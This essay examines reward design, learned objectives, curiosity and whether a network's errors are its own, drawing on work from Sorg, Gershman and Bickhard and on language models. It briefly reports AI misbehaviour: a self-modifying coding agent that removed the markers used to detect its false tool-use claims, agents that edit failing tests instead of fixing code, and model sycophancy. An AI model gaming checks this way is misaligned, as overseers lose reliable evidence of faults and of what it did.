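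A second experiment hid food in boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat at once. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a slightly smaller penalty for being hungry beside a half-open box than for being hungry elsewhere. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, which an observer might describe as play, and they ate at nearly full speed as soon as food arrived. Agents that learned from fitness alone had to start from scratch at step 10,000.

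In principle, an agent that learned from fitness alone could have discovered that drinking and opening boxes lead to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because real agents are limited. They separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's internal reward, which guides learning, and search for the internal reward that leads the agent to score highest on the designer's reward.

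One of their agents was a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The bird couldn't see worms from a distance or remember where it had already looked. The internal reward combined eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c for taking an action it had last taken in that spot c steps earlier, so the bonus was 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus.

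| Agent | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 2 |
| Moving at random | about 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | about 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where worms could be | about 23,100 |

The designer wanted only worms, but an agent rewarded only for worms did far worse than chance. In a version where the bird could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead, the internal reward helped at intermediate depths. At a depth of eight steps, enough to reach any worm, the designer's own reward was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the advantage of giving an agent a separate goal disappears as the agent's limits are removed. If so, a bonus that compensates for a weak agent's forgetfulness might only distract a stronger one, and the designer would have to search for a new reward after every improvement to the agent.

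In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis reduce the computation needed to search for a good reward by using the agent's experience to improve the reward during its life. The designer's measure still determines what counts as an improvement.

### Machine-written rewards and learning rules

A table of four numbers is easy to search, but *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) went further and evolved small programs that compute rewards. Some of these programs helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. Language models now make such searches much more flexible because they can write plausible code from a description of the task.

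In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates in each round, and the system trained a policy on each one in simulation. The system kept the candidate whose policy did best on a success measure that a person had written, and gave GPT-4 that policy's training statistics to guide the next round. The resulting rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This fits the argument of Sorg and colleagues, because people had a success measure and still needed a different reward for training. But the comparison used the same measure that guided the search, so it can't show whether the winning policies did anything that the measure missed.

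Researchers can also search for the learning rule itself. David Chalmers did this around 1990 for networks without hidden units. His candidate rules computed a weight change from the input, the output, the target, the current weight and the products of pairs of these, and a genetic algorithm evolved the coefficients. The candidates included the delta rule, since η(t − y)x equals ηtx − ηyx, and the algorithm found it along with other successful rules. Chalmers still supplied the targets and chose the tasks used to evaluate the rules.

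In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a reinforcement-learning rule found by meta-learning, which means training the procedure that trains the agent. The rule was a neural network that took an agent's recent outputs and rewards and produced targets for updating the agent's policy and predictions. The researchers did not specify what some of these predictions should mean. They improved the rule by following the gradient of the total reward that agents earned after learning with it. On 57 Atari games, it outperformed the published rules that people had designed, and it also did very well on games not used in the search. The evidence comes mostly from games, where the score is unambiguous and easy to obtain, and the rule was trained to increase those scores, not to replace them with another objective.

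*What Should a Neuron Aim For?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) gives each hidden unit its own objective. The unit receives the image, the correct label during training, and the activity of its neighbours. Its objective is a weighted sum of 19 terms that measure how its output draws on these sources. One term measures information in the output that the image and the label both provide but the neighbours do not. The researchers set the weights either by reasoning about what a useful unit should do or by numerical optimisation. Their networks classified handwritten digits about as well as networks trained with backpropagation.

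### Curiosity and the noisy screen

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines intrinsic rewards as those that depend only on what an agent observes during its life. A designer writes the formula once and can use it in any environment. The usual version trains a second network to predict the agent's next observation and uses the prediction error as the reward. The agent then goes where the network's predictions are poor. As the predictions improve there, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

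A screen of random noise breaks this scheme. Suppose each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel however long the agent watches. An unexplored corridor might give a larger error at first, but that error falls to zero once the agent knows the corridor. The agent therefore earns the most in the long run by staying in front of the screen. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a television to a simulated maze, with an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

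The trouble comes from treating all error as something the agent could learn to remove. One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in error, instead of error. The agent then gets no reward from the noisy screen, where its error stays at 0.25, but gets reward from the corridor until it knows it. In practice the agent has to estimate the fall from noisy samples, so it can mistake a chance dip for progress. Another remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that help identify the agent's last action, which leaves out most noise. This fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect the channel.

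Empowerment avoids prediction error altogether. It rewards states in which the agent's choice of action has many distinguishable effects, measured as

H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

and maximised over the agent's ways of choosing. Here H is entropy, s the current state, A the action and S′ the next state. In an open square with four moves to four different squares, this is 2 bits. Pure noise adds equally to both terms and cancels. If one button brings up a random channel, all the channels together count as a single effect.

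But suppose the television has 100 channels the agent can select by number. The screen is then worth at least 6.6 bits, more than three times as much as the open square, so the agent stays to change channels. Belikov notes that an agent with this reward can remain in a small area with many states to switch between. Each formula for curiosity removes one trap but leaves another, because it is a proxy for useful exploration and can reward useless behaviour.

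### Gershman's subjective functions

Curiosity formulas usually add a bonus to a goal that the designer has already set. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goal. He defines a subjective function as a higher-order objective that depends on features of the agent, such as what it already knows, rather than on an external task. Two agents with the same subjective function can therefore pursue different goals in the same environment.

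In his version, a goal is a state g, and the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Let V be the discounted reward the agent will really get by pursuing g, and V̂ its current estimate. The agent chooses the goal with the highest expected prediction error, the discounted sum of its future temporal-difference errors. The intermediate estimates in that sum cancel, as they do in reward shaping, which leaves

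U = V − V̂

This assumes that the estimate stays frozen, or changes slowly, while the agent pursues the goal.

| Goal, with invented values | V | V̂ | V − V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a familiar door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Climb a fence for the first time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jump over the house | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent climbs the fence. When it has learned what to expect, V̂ rises to 0.6, the prediction error disappears and the agent looks for another goal. For any single goal, V̂ is a constant, so an agent maximising U pursues that goal as efficiently as an ordinary reward-maximiser would. Subtracting V̂ affects only how the agent compares goals.

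The proposal handles the noisy screen well because random pixels don't change the reward for reaching a goal, so they produce no reward prediction error. A gamble with a known average pays more than expected on some tries and less on others, and the differences cancel. Gershman contrasts this with agents that seek errors of either sign, which may spend much of their time in unpleasant states because results there are worse than expected.

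An agent that sets its own rewards might also be able to cheat. Declaring every state rewarding doesn't work for long, because V̂ soon rises to match. Deliberately learning slowly works better, because it keeps V̂ low and the error high. Gershman proposes mixing in the ordinary value, so that the agent maximises V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. Slow learning then has a drawback, but the protection depends on α. He suggests that people may differ in α and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

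A harder problem is where the agent gets V from. If V̂ is its best estimate of V, the agent expects no surprise from any goal and has no reason to prefer one goal over another. It needs a second forecast that differs from V̂, perhaps based on how often it has underrated similar goals. Gershman says the agent must anticipate which goals will produce positive errors, but he doesn't specify how, and he concedes that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

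Gershman's evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment he cites, four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil from a wall mostly took one within easy reach, while those invited to play a game to get it preferred one they had to jump for. Other studies found that people choose tasks on which they are improving. These findings fit the theory, but simpler accounts of learning progress predict them too. The theory also explains why some people avoid information and others seek it, by supposing that the first group is too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. This explanation needs an independent measure of optimism, which Gershman mostly lacks.

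### Reward in animals and brains

Psychologists long explained animal motivation by homeostasis, the processes that keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. In Clark Hull's theory, a departure from these limits creates a drive, and reducing the drive is rewarding. If the reward is how much closer the animal gets to a body temperature of 37 degrees, warming up from 35 to 36 gives a reward of 1. An animal can't gain by chilling itself by one degree and then warming up again, because with a discount of 0.9 it loses 1 and then regains only 0.9.

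Drives don't explain all behavior. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite findings that hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and that monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Learned association with food can't explain this well, because children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is rewarded. Exploration also doesn't fade the way a learned reward does when its link with food ends. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself, and that exploring differs from eating only in how directly it contributes to reproduction.

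Part of the brain's training signal is well established. In recordings from the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to come. This pattern matches a temporal-difference error. Gershman cites a 2009 study in which dopamine neurons responded more to cues that carried advance information about a reward, and the size of the difference predicted how strongly the animal preferred informative cues. The study doesn't show that the neurons caused the preference.

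The textbook picture, in which dopamine broadcasts a single number, is probably too simple. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features. Dopamine also evaluates behaviour without giving each neuron a target, and researchers still don't know how the cortex works out which connections to change. Schneider and colleagues designed local objectives because a neuron has access only to the signals that reach it.

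### Whether the designer ever leaves

According to the regress argument, a system still has a designer-specified error signal even if a machine finds its objective.

1. Some outer criterion selects every learned objective.
2. In engineering, a person chose that criterion.
3. So the designer has moved up a level and has not left.

| What the system finds | Search | Outer criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network (Ackley and Littman) | Simulated natural selection | Survival and reproduction in a world the researchers built |
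| Weights that produce targets (Nolfi and Parisi) | Genetic algorithm | Food collected |
| Values for four states (Singh and colleagues) | Trying all 3,240 candidates | Time spent not hungry |
| Reward code (Eureka) | Proposals by GPT-4, tested in simulation | A success measure written by a person |
| Rule that sets targets (Oh and colleagues) | Gradient ascent | Game scores |
| A goal (Gershman) | The agent's own choice | Expected prediction error |

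The first premise needs a small correction, because an evaluation network that drifts after selection relaxes is an objective that no criterion picked. This doesn't support removing the designer, since an objective left to chance is no more the learner's own than one selected by a criterion. Otherwise the table supports both premises. Gershman's agent chooses its goals, but Gershman chose prediction error as the measure it values, based on five requirements that include covering many goals and resisting self-deception. He makes the same point about meta-learned losses, which researchers tie to task performance because otherwise the search could make the loss trivially easy to satisfy.

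The second premise is about engineering, so biological evolution, which has no designer, does not contradict it. Evolution does refute the stronger claim that every objective must ultimately come from someone's choice. Simulated evolution is different because a researcher sets its rules. Ackley and Littman did not write a score, but they decided what food gave energy and when a creature could reproduce. With different rules, different evaluation networks would have survived.

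Open-ended search is a better candidate because it is meant to work without an objective. Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, keeps individuals whose behaviour differs from that of earlier ones. In one of their experiments, simulated robots had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Selecting robots that ended near the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and selecting for novelty solved it in 39. Other methods set a minimal criterion, such as staying alive, and treat everything that meets it as equally good.

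Hamidi and Deacon argue that such a process has no single ranking, since organisms in different niches aren't better or worse than one another. They may be right, but the second premise requires only a criterion, which need not rank everything. The maze researchers chose to compare robots by where they ended up. If they had compared top speeds, the search would have kept fast robots that made no progress through the maze. Someone also has to set the minimal criterion and build the world in which candidates meet it.

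Recent systems that rewrite themselves combine open-ended search with a conventional score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, kept an archive of coding agents that modified their own code, including weaker agents whose descendants might do better. Its score on a sample of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers set it to reduce false claims about having used its tools, one agent removed the markers they used to detect such claims, so reward hacking occurred in the self-modification process itself.

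The argument therefore holds for every engineered system in the table, but a designer can fix the outer criterion completely without knowing which objective it will select. The criterion of Singh and colleagues mentioned only hunger, and the penalty for thirst came from the agent's limits and the facts of its world. Similarly, the designer of a language model fixes the rule for the next word without reading the corpus. The designer is still responsible for the criterion, but may be surprised by the objective it selects.

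Hamidi and Deacon think the regress in nature has to end in something more basic than evolution. Reward depends on homeostasis, and homeostasis on evolution, but evolution requires something that already maintains and copies itself. Their candidate is a pair of chemical processes, one that makes catalysts and one that encloses them in a container, each of which would exhaust itself without the other. Such a unit could succeed or fail at persisting without anyone setting that standard. They admit they haven't shown how anything similar would arise in a brain. An engineer who built one would still choose its ingredients and surroundings, but not a score for it to maximise.

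## Whether the error is an error for the network

A person chose the criterion behind every engineered objective in the last section. Some philosophers and psychologists draw the stronger conclusion that a trained network is wrong only from its designer's point of view. The delta-rule example seems to support them, since the network's output was a mistake only because of the target the designer chose.

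Whether an output is wrong, whether the system can detect the error, and who set the standard are separate questions. A thermostat detects and corrects departures from 20 degrees, although a person chose that temperature. A frog that snaps at a drifting seed and swallows it has failed to catch food, even if it doesn't detect the mistake and nobody set the standard.

### System-detectable error

Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that a state represents something for a system only if it can be wrong in a way that the system itself can detect. He calls this condition system-detectable error. Bickhard and Campbell (1996) explain in *Topologies of Learning and Development* that for an error to be detectable, it must be able to affect what the system does or learns next, but the system doesn't have to be aware of it.

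Suppose a scientist finds cells in a frog's brain that fire when a fly passes. The scientist can see both the cells and what triggers them, and so can tell that the cells are wrong when they fire at a pebble. The frog can't make this comparison. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard calls this an observer semantics, because the link between cells and flies has a meaning only for the observer. He makes the same point about symbols in a computer, whose meaning comes from the designer or the user.

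On Bickhard's account, the frog has an expectation. The firing indicates that flicking its tongue will lead to eating. If the frog flicks and gets nothing to eat, the failure shows up in its own later input. He concludes that the frog represents the chance to flick and eat, not the fly.

### The learning argument

Bickhard and Campbell use this idea to argue that only expectations about interaction can be learned.

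1. Learning requires a change inside the system. Storing one picture of a chair doesn't equip anyone to recognise other chairs.
2. Such a change is appropriate only after an error, because changing a system that is succeeding risks undoing whatever made it succeed.
3. The error has to trigger the change, so it must be available to the system and not only to someone watching.
4. If the system could already tell by itself which results were right, it would have nothing to learn. It must therefore produce an output and get feedback from outside.
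5. That feedback can only contradict an expectation that a certain output, under certain conditions, would lead to a certain input.
6. So only expectations about interaction can be wrong for the system, and only they can be representations that it learns.

The last step assumes that a representation must be something the system could find to be false.

Any input counts as an error and triggers learning if the system isn't prepared for it, given what it has just done, so the feedback need not be a special error signal. For example, a robot that pushes a door may have instructions only for moving through the open doorway. If the door stays shut, those instructions don't apply, and the robot has to find others.

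Bickhard and Campbell concede that designers and evolution can also build in error signals, such as pain. But they argue that a system that does nothing would process a pain input like any other input, because nothing the system did could have caused it. They also argue that not every error signal can be built in, because not all learning depends on external reward or punishment. A system can also learn by testing its attempts against its own goal, but only by the criteria for error that it already contains.

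Bickhard applies the same argument to neural networks. A network that sorts input patterns does the same kind of job as a sensory receptor, and neither takes its inputs to be about anything. He writes in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* that networks give "at best correspondences, not known correspondences", except to a user, designer or observer. He thinks a network could still be useful as part of a larger system. It could detect the pattern that flies make, and the larger system could use the result to decide when to flick its tongue. The representation would then belong to the larger system.

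### Learning without output

The argument implies that a system with no output can't learn. Consider a device that watches a traffic light and records how often it is red. After three reds in four observations, its estimate is 0.75. If the fifth is also red, the estimate rises to 0.8. The device has learned something about its surroundings without acting on them, and the fifth observation didn't show that 0.75 was wrong. One can also write the update as a correction:

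0.75 + ⅕ × (1 − 0.75) = 0.8

This is the delta rule with an input of 1 and a learning rate of ⅕. The same change can therefore be described as counting or as learning from error, which weakens the second step.

Bickhard and Campbell anticipate such cases. They accept that a passive system can pick up statistics, and that some people might call this learning. But they object that the device can only choose among responses built into it beforehand, and can't, for instance, start recording the time between reds.

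This objection would also apply to animals. Gradient descent is a fixed rule for changing weights, but evolution presumably fixed the basic rules by which an animal's brain changes too. These rules limit the possible results without specifying which one learning will produce. Elman's network learned to separate animate nouns from inanimate ones, although neither the learning rule nor the targets specified that distinction. The objection is stronger against systems that are supposed to get better at learning, which are the main subject of Bickhard and Campbell's paper.

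The fourth step has a similar weakness, because recognising a right answer can be much easier than producing one. A program that can check any completed sudoku grid can still learn to solve puzzles faster. Bickhard and Campbell reply to such cases by dividing the system. The part that makes attempts sends them to the part that checks them, so the first part has an output and gets feedback. But then the feedback need not come from the outside world, and whether an error is internal depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

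### Whether the optimiser is part of the system

For any network in training, whether the error is an error for the network depends on whether "the network" includes the optimiser, the program that uses the error signal to change the weights. If "the network" means only the calculation from input to output, the error signal never reaches it, but it doesn't learn either, because it can't change its own weights. If the network includes the optimiser, the error is available to it by Bickhard and Campbell's definition, because the error triggers the change in the weights and sets its direction. Saying that a network learns but has no access to its errors is therefore inconsistent, because each claim relies on a different definition of the network.

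Engineers can use one optimiser on many networks and usually remove it when training ends, so there is reason to draw the network's boundary narrowly and leave the optimiser out. The processes that change an animal's brain, by contrast, remain part of the animal. This difference matters for a network in use, but it doesn't show that the error is unavailable during training.

The system's boundary also shouldn't be so wide that it includes the targets, because the system would then already contain the right answers. The most natural choice is to count the network and the optimiser as the system, and the targets as inputs that arrive after each output.

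### Whether prediction counts as interaction

With this boundary, a language model in pretraining has expectations that later input can contradict, because it assigns probabilities to the next word before that word arrives. But the text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, so the model's output has no effect on its later input. Bickhard and Campbell require such an effect because, they argue, nothing would otherwise distinguish an input that signals an error from any other input.

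A prediction provides that distinction. The error is a mismatch between the expected input and the actual one, so no input has to be marked as an error in advance. A listener notices a wrong note in a familiar tune without having played anything. Bickhard and Campbell's own definition supports this, since under it any input can count as an error if the system is unprepared for it.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) describes a neural circuit that makes such comparisons itself. Some units stand for concepts, such as salt, and separate error units respond when observations differ from expectations. If someone is curing meat and salt is missing, an error unit for salt becomes active, which can lead the person to fetch some. The error can guide action as well as learning.

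Acting does teach things that watching can't. Someone who only watches a barometer learns that a falling needle tends to come before rain, but pushing the needle down helps show that it doesn't cause the rain. The controller in the ball-throwing example needed real throws for a similar reason. The fifth step of the argument is therefore right about expectations concerning a system's own actions, but a system can also have expectations about events it doesn't influence.

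### Pain, loss functions and whose ends they serve

A network doesn't choose its loss function, but an animal doesn't choose to feel pain either. If pain can make an error available to an animal, a loss can do the same for a network and its optimiser. People designed the loss, but that isn't a reason to treat it differently, at least for Bickhard, who thinks people could build machines with representations of their own. He sketches one that classifies its situation, picks a strategy for reaching a goal and detects its mistake if the strategy fails.

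Critics can still say that the network's goal isn't its own. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle's distinction between intrinsic and imposed ends. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that. Fourie groups AI systems with the bed, since their ends come from design, training and deployment.

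Bickhard's account of function offers one way to draw this line without Aristotle. A process serves a function for a system if it helps to keep the system going. A flame's heat, for example, keeps it burning and draws in fresh oxygen, and pain helps an animal avoid injury. A low loss helps a classifier persist only because people keep the networks that do well. But people also keep dairy cows for their milk, and a cow's pain still tracks damage to the cow itself. The important difference is that a classifier's loss tracks the gap between an output and a label. This difference affects whose interests are at stake in an error, but not whether the system can register the error.

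Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, examined an imposed goal in simulated creatures with very small neural networks. The creatures had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Of 50 populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, 13 reached perfect performance. The networks in 6 of these 13 had feedback connections, while those in the other 7 passed signals in one direction only.

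Albantakis argues that a goal can mean something for a system only if the system's parts constrain one another, which rules out the one-way networks. This conclusion depends on integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. The experiment shows only that two networks can meet the same goal equally well while differing in the property she thinks matters. Good performance therefore can't show that a goal belongs to the system.

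### Error fixed by history

In the 1980s, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed a rival view, on which a history of selection or learning determines what counts as an error. This view explains how a frog can mistake a pebble for a fly. If a brain state represented whatever makes it fire, a state that fires at both flies and pebbles would represent "fly or pebble" and could never be wrong.

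*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in using a behaviour's history to explain what counts as success or failure. Frogs snap at small, dark, flying things, and the habit lasted because those things were usually nutritious. Catching a pebble is therefore a failure, whether or not the frog notices. For Shea, this history can be natural selection, the behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival, or learning from feedback.

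Training a network is learning from feedback, so this account applies to the X-ray classifier that relied on a hospital's marker. Training preserved the classifier's outputs near 1 because they matched targets that recorded pneumonia. When it outputs 0.99 for a healthy patient whose image has the marker, it makes the same kind of mistake as the frog. It responds to the marker, as the frog responds to small dark things, but training preserved that response because of its link to pneumonia.

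This account leaves open whether the network's task was instead to match the radiologists' records, since the recorded targets directly caused the weight changes. For every patient whom a radiologist mislabelled, the two descriptions of the task differ on which output counts as an error.

Bickhard's main reply is that a frog can't know anything about its evolutionary history, let alone compare that history with the pebble in front of it. Only an observer could make that comparison. The frog therefore can't detect an error that depends on history or use it to guide its behaviour.

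But the frog can detect its error without consulting its history. A banknote is counterfeit because of where it came from, yet a shop's scanner can detect it by its ink. In the same way, the frog's history can make catching a pebble a failure, while the frog detects the failure by the pebble's taste. Bickhard's own account needs a similar distinction between what makes a flick fail and what the frog can detect. Bickhard and Campbell say that a frog can detect that its flick has failed, but has no information about which conditions in its surroundings would have made it succeed.

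Bickhard's stronger objection is that the past can affect a system only through present processes. On his account of function, the working heart of a lion that had just popped into existence would have a function, even though the lion had no ancestors. The same problem would arise for networks if a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained classifier. The two networks would give identical answers, but on a strictly historical view only the trained one could make errors.

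*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a similar case, the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by chance. It suggests that such a system could acquire representations once it began to learn from feedback and develop stable patterns of success and failure. On this view, the system would still need a history, but a short one would be enough.

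The historical view also explains how an error signal can be mistaken. Suppose a damaged nerve causes an animal pain at every step, although walking does it no harm. If the pain triggers learning, each step seems to be an error for the animal on Bickhard and Campbell's account. On a historical account, the pain can be treated as a false alarm, because pain evolved to track injury. The historical view therefore better explains what makes something an error, although the idea of system-detectable error better explains how an error can guide a system.

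### What philosophers conclude about language models

If training history fixes what counts as an error, a language model's errors depend on how people trained it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* illustrates this with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict the next word is right, by the standard of its training, to answer "Warsaw". For a model also trained to give truthful answers, the same answer is an error.

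The paper's reason is that pretraining takes no account of whether a likely continuation is false, whereas human raters reject false answers because they are false. But raters can reward only answers they believe, and in the example most of them would still believe that the capital is Warsaw. Like the probability of a sentence, the reward model's score only correlates with truth. The sycophancy of GPT-4o showed that approval and accuracy can diverge. Whether truth becomes the standard therefore depends on how closely the raters' judgements followed the facts.

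The choice of standard affects how to interpret experiments. In one experiment the paper discusses, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it matched a city's true location less well, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. The researchers measured success by whether the answers were true. The paper argues that they should have measured whether the answers were probable, because the model had only been pretrained.

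*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about training on human feedback. If this training rewards a model for truthful statements, producing them becomes one of the model's functions, and a false statement misrepresents the world. This can hold even if the model is often wrong, just as prey animals can represent predators while often mistaking harmless things for them.

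They also argue that a prompt can set a standard for a model whose weights are frozen. Suppose a prompt pairs several colour names with the numbers that screens use to display them, then asks for the numbers for cyan. A wrong answer fails the prompt's standard, although that standard lasts only as long as the prompt does. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks in response whether models could succeed equally well without such a connection to the world. If they could, the connection wouldn't explain their success, but their answers could still be wrong.

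Other philosophers deny that the outputs have meanings of their own. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the models lack the intentions that meaning requires. It says that a person asked the way from Jackson Heights to New York University thinks about possible routes, while a model works on sequences of tokens. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, a system's own capacity to be about something, from derived intentionality, which depends on people's interpretations. If a model's answers have only derived intentionality, wrong directions to the university are false only as people interpret them.

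*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the point about the designer more directly. It considers a proposed type of system that plans with a simplified model of the world. The designer supplies the objectives and the stopping conditions, so nothing in the system determines which details it is correct to leave out. This is the regress argument from the last section applied to meaning. It shows that the standard comes from outside the system, but a system can detect departures from a standard it didn't set, as a thermostat does.

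The evidence about the models' inner workings is also disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representations like those in biological cognition partly drive the models' behaviour. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) holds that the findings it reviews fit systems tuned to patterns in text rather than to what the text is about, though it doesn't claim to prove that the models lack representations. Even if the models have representations, that wouldn't show whether they can register an error, which depends on whether feedback reaches the system and affects what it does.

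### Three hard cases

| Case | The error | What responds to the error | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen image classifier | Calling a healthy patient sick | Nothing in the network | The designer, with labels from radiologists |
| The same classifier during training | Departing from the label | The optimiser, which changes the weights | The designer, with labels from radiologists |
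| Agent that runs code and revises it | Failing a test | The agent's next attempt | Whoever wrote the test |

Suppose a hospital uses a frozen copy of the classifier that relies on the marker. It outputs 0.99 for a healthy patient, a doctor corrects the record, and the next day it outputs 0.99 for the same image. The correction never reaches the classifier, so the error isn't system-detectable. An output of 0.6 would have indicated uncertainty, but it wouldn't have been a response to the mistake either.

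Even so, the error does not depend entirely on the designer's point of view. The patient is healthy whatever the designer thinks, and on the historical account the output fails at the task that training gave it even if nobody notices. The hospital could also feed the doctors' corrections to a program that adjusts the threshold for a diagnosis. The system as a whole could then detect the error, although the network still could not.

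Suppose that, during training, a classifier outputs 0.9 for an image labelled 0 (no pneumonia). The error signal is −0.9, and the optimiser changes the weights to lower the output, so the network and the optimiser together register the error. If the patient does have pneumonia and the radiologist missed it, the error signal is still −0.9, and training moves the network away from the right answer. The system can detect that the output differs from the label, but not whether the output is wrong about the patient.

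A check like the one Northcutt and colleagues used could flag the label as suspicious, but the flag alone wouldn't show whether the network or the label was wrong.

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to write a function that averages a list of numbers. The agent's first version works on ordinary lists, but one test expects 0 for an empty list, and there the program stops with a division-by-zero error message. The agent reads the message, adds a line to handle empty lists and reruns the tests, which pass.

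This fits Bickhard's requirements well. The agent acts, the result depends on what it did, and the failure changes what it does next. Its weights stay the same, so it has learned only if changes that last for one task count as learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably say they do, since they count learning from examples in a prompt.

A critic could reply that the agent produces a fix only because fixes usually follow failure messages in its training text, not because it detects an error. One could test this by asking the agent to write a test that should fail until someone adds a missing feature. If the agent leaves that failing test alone but fixes the code when a test should pass, it is responding to the mismatch between the result and its task, not just to the word "failed". This would be good evidence of system-detectable error, though it wouldn't show that the agent is aware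 of the error or cares about it.

An agent can detect a test failure even though people wrote the test, just as a student can find a mistake in a sum without having invented arithmetic. But the test can be wrong, and then it can mislead the agent. If the user would rather have an error message for an empty list than a false average of 0, the first version of the code was right and the test is wrong. An agent that relies on the test alone will then replace the correct code with incorrect code.

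The test's standard also isn't the agent's own in Bickhard's sense of function, unless passing the test helps the agent persist. Some agents detect the failure but edit the test instead of the code, which removes the evidence and leaves the fault in place.
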